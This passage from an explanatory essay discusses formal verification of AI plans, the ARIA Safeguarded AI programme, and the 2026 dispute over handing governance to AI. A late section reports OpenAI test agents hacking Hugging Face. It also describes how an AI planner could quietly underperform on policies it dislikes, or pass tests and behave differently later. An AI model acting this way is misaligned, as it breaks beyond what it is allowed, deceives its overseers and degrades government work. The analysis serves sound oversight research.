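ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, with applications due on 1 October 2025. On 28 November it announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway.

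ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She says timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

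The £18 million now goes towards open-source tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical models, specifications and proofs. The programme also funds ways for people to review specifications, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. Its first application is security-critical software. Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate group attacks what they build. Energy, transport and medical devices remain longer-term goals.

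The first application teams mostly did groundwork, as originally planned. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built mathematical models of those supply chains, identified promising uses for AI and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Other projects included simulating drug manufacturing at AstraZeneca and improving the design of clinical trials at Lindus Health.

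A team at Oxford worked on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a method for doing this with large numbers of devices within the grid's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by adjusting their own power use. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this kind of AI. The programme aimed to end with an organisation running a gatekeeper in practice, but ARIA cancelled the phase that was meant to take physical applications further.

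### Software has exact rules

Proofs work best for software, because code specifies exactly what a program should do at each step. Ammann cites an American military project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

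The project found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude also fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected versions safe.

In software, the specification can sometimes come from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from the proof checker Rocq to another, Lean. A program used the original statements to work out the conditions any correct translation had to meet, and AI models produced verified translations of 97% of them. An economy has no source code from which to derive the conditions a good plan must meet.

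Even software proofs leave gaps. Anthropic and Theorem's results cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, reports that testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a memory error. The error was in the Lean software that runs the program, which the proof did not cover.

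The published description can also differ from the program people use. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and other researchers, proves which language model wrote a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team did not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code match.

Working out what to prove may be harder than proving it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. In one method, an AI model wrote informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 bugs when researchers told it the rules, but only eight when it had to infer them from the code.

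### Systems without an exact model

No exact model exists for a cell, the climate or an economy. Virtual cells often predict the effects of drugs incorrectly, climate models give different results for where to inject aerosols, and taxpayers change their behaviour when the rules change. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand.

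In such cases, they propose that AI build the model. A language model could write it as a program that people can read, or a learning system could infer many possible models from data and give each a probability. The main difficulty with the first approach is likely to be making the predictions accurate.

They also suggest conservative ranges instead of precise predictions for human behaviour and other highly complex systems. The model can list everything that people might plausibly do without predicting what they will choose, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe in every case.

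This kind of caution allows less action as uncertainty grows. Suppose a survey of a fishery finds 600 tonnes of fish, and the specification requires at least 400 to remain after fishing. If the survey is exact, the verifier can approve a catch of 200 tonnes. If the true stock could be anywhere from 450 to 750 tonnes, it can approve only 50. If the stock could be as low as 380, it could not approve even a complete ban on fishing.

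Planners can also use several models. Suppose the chance that a plan causes a disaster is one in a million according to one model, and one in ten according to another. Someone who is 99% confident in the first model should still put the overall risk at about one in a thousand. If the plan has to be safe in both models, the verifier will reject it. But this check cannot catch an error that the models share, such as omitting an effect that nobody has discovered.

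Restricting the AI to a narrow task makes the model easier to check. The verifier might approve a plan for one day and require a new proof, based on fresh measurements, before the next. Engineers can also combine precise models of machinery with broad ranges for human behaviour. This approach could work well for a hospital's backup generators, but a national economic plan cannot be this narrow, since it affects nearly everything people buy and do.

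Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would itself need accurate models, so such models must be possible. But a model good enough for an attack might be far from good enough for a safety proof, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

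They also argue, more convincingly, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A written assumption can still be false, but outsiders can challenge it, as someone could have challenged Spain's assumption that generators would follow the voltage rules.

Ammann suggests that climate and macroeconomic models may have to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong, just as a Soviet planning table could balance even if factories had falsified every number in it.

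### Limits of specifications and proofs

A proof is also only as useful as its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that Goodhart's law applies to any measure used in its place. Their example is an AI "climate agent" that would design geoengineering proven to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. That goal leaves open which temperature to aim for and how to weigh one country's drought against another's flood. Outsiders could at least read the specification and object, which is harder when the goal is encoded in a neural network.

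In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a more fundamental limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan proves that for any fixed, reliable proof system, once n is large enough, the system can never prove a statement of the form "this case follows the rules and its complexity is greater than n".

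The proof works by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the case it described. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus roughly log n bits to specify n, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. It would then describe, in fewer than n bits, a case whose complexity was supposedly greater than n.

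This argument depends entirely on the claim about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that such claims are unprovable beyond some threshold, and they remain unprovable when "follows the rules" is added. This does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no verifier can certify every rule-following case above some level of complexity. Suppose the rule is that a string must begin with a zero. Half of all strings obey it, including extremely complex ones, and a checker can certify any of them by looking at the first digit.

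Verification has limits. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to settle every case, because it can reject any plan that lacks a valid proof. Hasan also recommends that each case carry its own certificate.

The gatekeeper will sometimes refuse a safe plan because nobody has found a proof in time. That may be acceptable if the existing controls can keep running. But in an emergency like the one in Spain, relying on them could cause a blackout.

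## Handing society's decisions to AI

A gatekeeper can check a plan against a specification, but someone has to write the specification and decide how much an AI system may do. In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let AI take over such decisions.

### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They also think humanity should do this in many cases, as long as it can do so safely. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions and did not say how many employees agree.

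Rival executives had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if people must give up all control over their future to get it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also reports that Wang thinks a better outcome would probably require the whole industry to change course.

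Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the industry's expectation of a handover to AI a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said in a lecture, which became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

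Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Axios the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints the reply in full. In it, he calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He writes that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up self-government even if those advocates were right. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

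He distinguishes this from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks that kind of automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors.

The distinction works well for a cancer drug, because doctors and patients still choose whether to use it, but less well for economic planning. Suppose a government tells an AI system to keep inflation at 2%. A higher interest rate puts some people out of work and earns others more on their savings, so setting the rate is more than a task, even though it looks like one. If the government has not said how to weigh those effects, the system's choice of rate will imply a weighting anyway.

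Critics doubted the denial. In February Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". *The Straits Times* noted that his reply did not address this. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism*, finding the reply consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The February quotation fits either reading, since "safety-critical cases" could include anything from driving a car to running a country.

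### What Amodei wrote about AI and the economy

Both sides cite Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after human planners adopted a few important policies, such as support for exports. He thought AI "finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that. In his most hopeful scenario, developing countries would grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, while one growing at 20% doubles in under four.

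In the essay, however, Amodei was somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem of central planning, and he did not think governments would or should hand their economic policy over to it even if it could.

Critics worry about a later passage, in which Amodei asks how people would live if AI did nearly all the work. In one possibility he describes, AI systems run a capitalist economy among themselves and distribute resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately "derived from human values". He lists this with other ideas, including a large universal basic income, and says they all have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation.

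Amodei was willing to consider an arrangement that is hard to tell apart from governing, though the essay does not propose putting AI in charge of the economy. A program that decides what to reward in people would have more influence over their lives than most ministries do. The phrase "derived from human values" also leaves open whose values would be used and who would derive the program from them.

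### Reasons to delegate

Some crises can grow much worse before a government agrees on a response. If infections double every three days, a government that takes three weeks to respond will face 128 times as many cases as it started with. An AI program with authority to act could order tests on the first day. But a government can get most of this speed by agreeing in advance on what a program may do in an emergency and for how long. The need for speed therefore justifies giving a program a few emergency powers, but not general authority to govern.

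Delegation might also help countries cooperate. Suppose two countries share a fish stock. A country gains 3 by overfishing, but its overfishing makes each country lose 2. Each country is therefore 1 better off if it overfishes, whatever the other does. But if both overfish, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. A planner in charge of both fleets could prevent this.

A treaty with penalties could also prevent overfishing, and governments would have to give an AI planner the same power to punish cheats. Governments usually lack the will to accept that power. In the London exercise on geoengineering, for example, the American and Chinese teams refused any rules that might bind them. AI could still make a treaty easier to reach by tracking boats or suggesting compromises, and it needs no authority to do either.

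People who favour delegation often point to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that software crashes less than human drivers, they say, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. This is a good argument about cars, because companies can count crashes over millions of similar journeys and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. It applies less well to a decision such as raising the retirement age, which a government makes once and whose opponents may disagree with the government about what counts as success.

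In *Against Against Handover* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes the broadest case for delegation. He argues only that trustworthy AI in positions of control might serve human interests well, and rejects the view that AI should replace humanity. He sees the state as a service provider. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he thinks we should treat legislators the same way. He argues that bad politicians have caused deaths that better ones would have prevented, so refusing a better alternative also harms people.

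But people agree on what a clean street looks like, whereas legislators mostly have to choose between groups who want different things. Citizens can also dismiss a legislator who chooses badly. Alexander partly answers this objection by imagining an AI system that has to win a presidential election. He assumes that the candidate is honest, humble and wiser than its rivals, so the example shows that such a candidate would be attractive, but not that voters could recognise one.

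Alexander argues that putting AI in control might protect people from one another. A would-be tyrant today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to suppress opposition, and either group can refuse. AI could replace both. If AI soldiers obeyed the president, the president could seize power, and requiring the approval of several officials would still let those officials seize power together. Alexander therefore suggests building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy, which would already be a kind of handover to AI.

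Somebody would still have to train those AI soldiers and define democracy for them. In a disputed election, that definition might determine who takes office. Human soldiers can be wrong about this too, but they grew up in different families and can disagree with one another, while a million copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion.

### When every city has the same planner

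Any planner shared by many places would have the same problem. Suppose 100 cities each face a 1% chance a year of a serious planning mistake. If the cities have separate planners whose mistakes are independent, about one city a year will fail, and the others can send help and avoid copying the plan that failed. If all 100 use one planner, they will all fail together about once a century, with no unharmed city left to help. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

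One advantage of a shared planner is that engineers who find a fault can correct it everywhere at once. They can also try each change in a few cities first. These trials catch faults that appear quickly, such as traffic jams, but they would miss a pension rule that takes 30 years to go wrong.

### Who controls the planner

Even a planner that made no mistakes would give great power to whoever could change its objective, update its software or switch it off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model suggests that AI could make central control more efficient, and therefore more tempting. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, has acknowledged the danger of concentrated power in his own industry. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the big decisions about AI.

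His remedy is democratic control, perhaps through joint oversight by several elected governments. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that nobody has voted on this. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles it trains Claude to follow, but the company decided what to do with their suggestions.

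Efforts to prevent a handover to AI can also concentrate power. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, describes him as willing to restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. That approach would leave control of AI with a very small group of people. To keep power from concentrating in either AI or that group, a government has to limit what the group may do with the AI it guards, and courts and legislatures need enough technical staff to check that it complies.

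### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and votes and consumer choices have less influence.

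A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has to keep people employed and reasonably content. If most of its money came from taxing a few companies that ran automated factories, it would have more reason to please those companies. They could then use their influence to weaken the laws that let citizens push back, and their wealth to shape what citizens read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence in one area could reinforce losses in others until they became practically irreversible.

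Having many AI systems may not be enough to keep people safe. In *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) prefers billions of AI systems working for the world's eight billion people to one or two that run everything. That would avoid a single point of failure, but companies would face the same trap as the two fishing countries. A company that stopped having people review its AI's decisions would save money and win customers until its rivals did the same. The advantage would then be gone, and no company would have human reviewers.

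There are already signs of this pressure. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he has not said where the limit should be. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that do so succeed.

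Supporters of central planning could use this race as an argument against their critics, since a single planner would have no competitors. But a law requiring every company to keep human reviewers would also stop the race, if inspectors enforced it and foreign companies could not undercut those that complied. People would also keep some leverage as voters and property owners, and could use their own AI advisers to understand what companies and governments were doing. Kulveit and colleagues are warning about incentives more than making a forecast, and how far the process would go depends on how well people use their leverage while they still have it.

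Skills can disappear in the same gradual way. If a finance ministry lets AI make all its forecasts, it may stop training forecasters. Twenty years later, the minister could still have the legal right to switch the AI off but have no staff who know how to make the forecasts.

### An objective that nobody can change

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, asks readers to imagine a button that would make China far more powerful than the United States but also make Americans richer than ever, with new medicines and no need to work. Americans could never regain the control they gave up. Klein suspects that many Americans would refuse this bargain, and points out that some optimistic visions of AI offer much the same one, with AI in China's place.

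Making a planner's objective permanent is risky even if the objective is good at the start. A planner that followed the values of a European parliament in 1850 would still be denying women the vote. Supporters reply that designers could allow the objective to change, or that a wise planner would accept correction. But a planner that chooses what people learn and how they earn a living will also influence the values it is supposed to follow, so people's approval of its objective would gradually become weaker evidence that the objective is good.

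A rough calculation shows how much permanence should slow a decision down. Suppose a planner has a 95% chance of being good, in which case it brings 1 unit of benefit a year. If it is bad and nobody can remove it, the loss is 100 units. Further testing has a 50% chance of exposing a bad planner. Testing for T years gives up 0.95T units of benefit on average and avoids an expected loss of

0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units,

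so it is worth waiting up to about 2.6 years. If people could instead remove a bad planner after losing only 2 units, the expected saving would be 0.05 units, and it would be worth waiting only 19 days. The numbers are invented, but they explain how people can agree about the benefits of AI and still disagree about haste. Someone who believes that a mistake can be undone will see most delay as waste.

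### Would the planner do what it was told?

All of this assumes that the planner pursues the objective it was given. Some AI systems have already done things nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson and The Straits Times.

Deliberately poor work by an AI planner could be much harder to recognise than a break-in. For example, training might leave a planner with an objection to some policy, and the planner might then do worse work on that policy without saying so.

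For a government, a planner that secretly does poor work would be worse than one that openly refuses. Officials can respond to a refusal, but if the planner quietly drafts a poor policy, they may conclude that the policy itself was a bad idea. A small drop in quality is also hard to detect. Suppose the planner completes 54% of its tasks correctly on that policy and 60% on others. With independent tasks and the usual statistical standards, a tester would need more than 1,000 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer could run that many, but a finance ministry writes one budget a year and never sees the best one the planner could have written.

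A planner could also pass its tests and behave differently later. It would keep facing new conditions, partly because its own decisions would change society, so good behaviour in its first year would be limited evidence of how it would behave in its twentieth.

The attack on Hugging Face does not show that a planner would seek power, and agents in a test are a poor guide to how a program would behave when making economic decisions for years. But a government would need evidence beyond general competence that a planner was pursuing the right objective. Amodei urges caution even in using AI for alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend, because people may not be able to trust the system's work. A government that relied on AI to prove that AI was safe enough to govern would face the same problem.

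### How much authority to give

Between using AI as a reference book and obeying it as a ruler, governments have several choices.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Officials, after seeing the AI's recommendation | Approval can become a formality |
| Narrow delegation with a right to reverse | The AI, within set limits and for a set time | Some effects cannot be reversed, and staff may lose the skill to take over |
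| Several competing planners | Different AI systems, with voters or officials choosing between them | The systems may share faults, collude or race |
| Full authority | The AI, including over its own objective | Nobody can correct a mistake the AI does not recognise |

AI seems safest when it only gives advice, provided officials have time to consider that advice. Ten officials who each work eight hours a day and share 500 daily recommendations have less than ten minutes for each one. Most people in that position would approve nearly everything. Google let the AI at its data centres act directly partly because of the work involved in carrying out its recommendations. A ministry could slow the drift towards letting AI decide by having staff solve a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, which would also maintain their skills. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous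 behaviour, wants governments to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI development. Similar reports could show how often officials overrule their software.

Narrow delegation to AI suits tasks with clear limits and quick results, such as timing traffic lights. A contractual right to reverse the delegation works only if someone notices the problem, knows how to run the system without the AI and can repair the damage. The last condition rules out delegating decisions that could do permanent harm, such as driving a fish stock to extinction. Authority that expires unless a legislature renews it is safer than authority that continues until someone objects, because people who depend on a system rarely act to end it.

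Using several AI planners allows people to compare them. *Against Against Handover* describes one version, a parliament in which every citizen has an AI representative, trained on that citizen's views, which negotiates with all the others. Citizens could override their representatives and vote directly. This is attractive because it would give ordinary people the patience and expertise that lobbyists pay for. But separate representatives offer little protection against a shared fault if most of them run on the same model. If 60% of citizens used representatives from the same company, and a fault switched 5% of those representatives' votes to the opposing side, 3% of all votes would shift, enough to turn a 51–49 majority into a 48–52 defeat.

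Giving an AI full authority has the weakest support. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the most extreme version in Alexander's essay, in which people satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would consent. Good behaviour in tests would not prove it benevolent, since that behaviour might not last once the AI was in charge. If the AI were that wise and benevolent, people could get much of the benefit by following its advice, while keeping the power to stop if they turned out to be wrong about it.

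Mowshowitz doubts that this middle ground would last. He argues that once superintelligent AI exists, every known alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to survive, because people who keep control will lose to those who hand it to AI. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak hopes to use AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in charge and trustworthy systems keep ahead of dangerous ones. But Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is not at least as bad as one.
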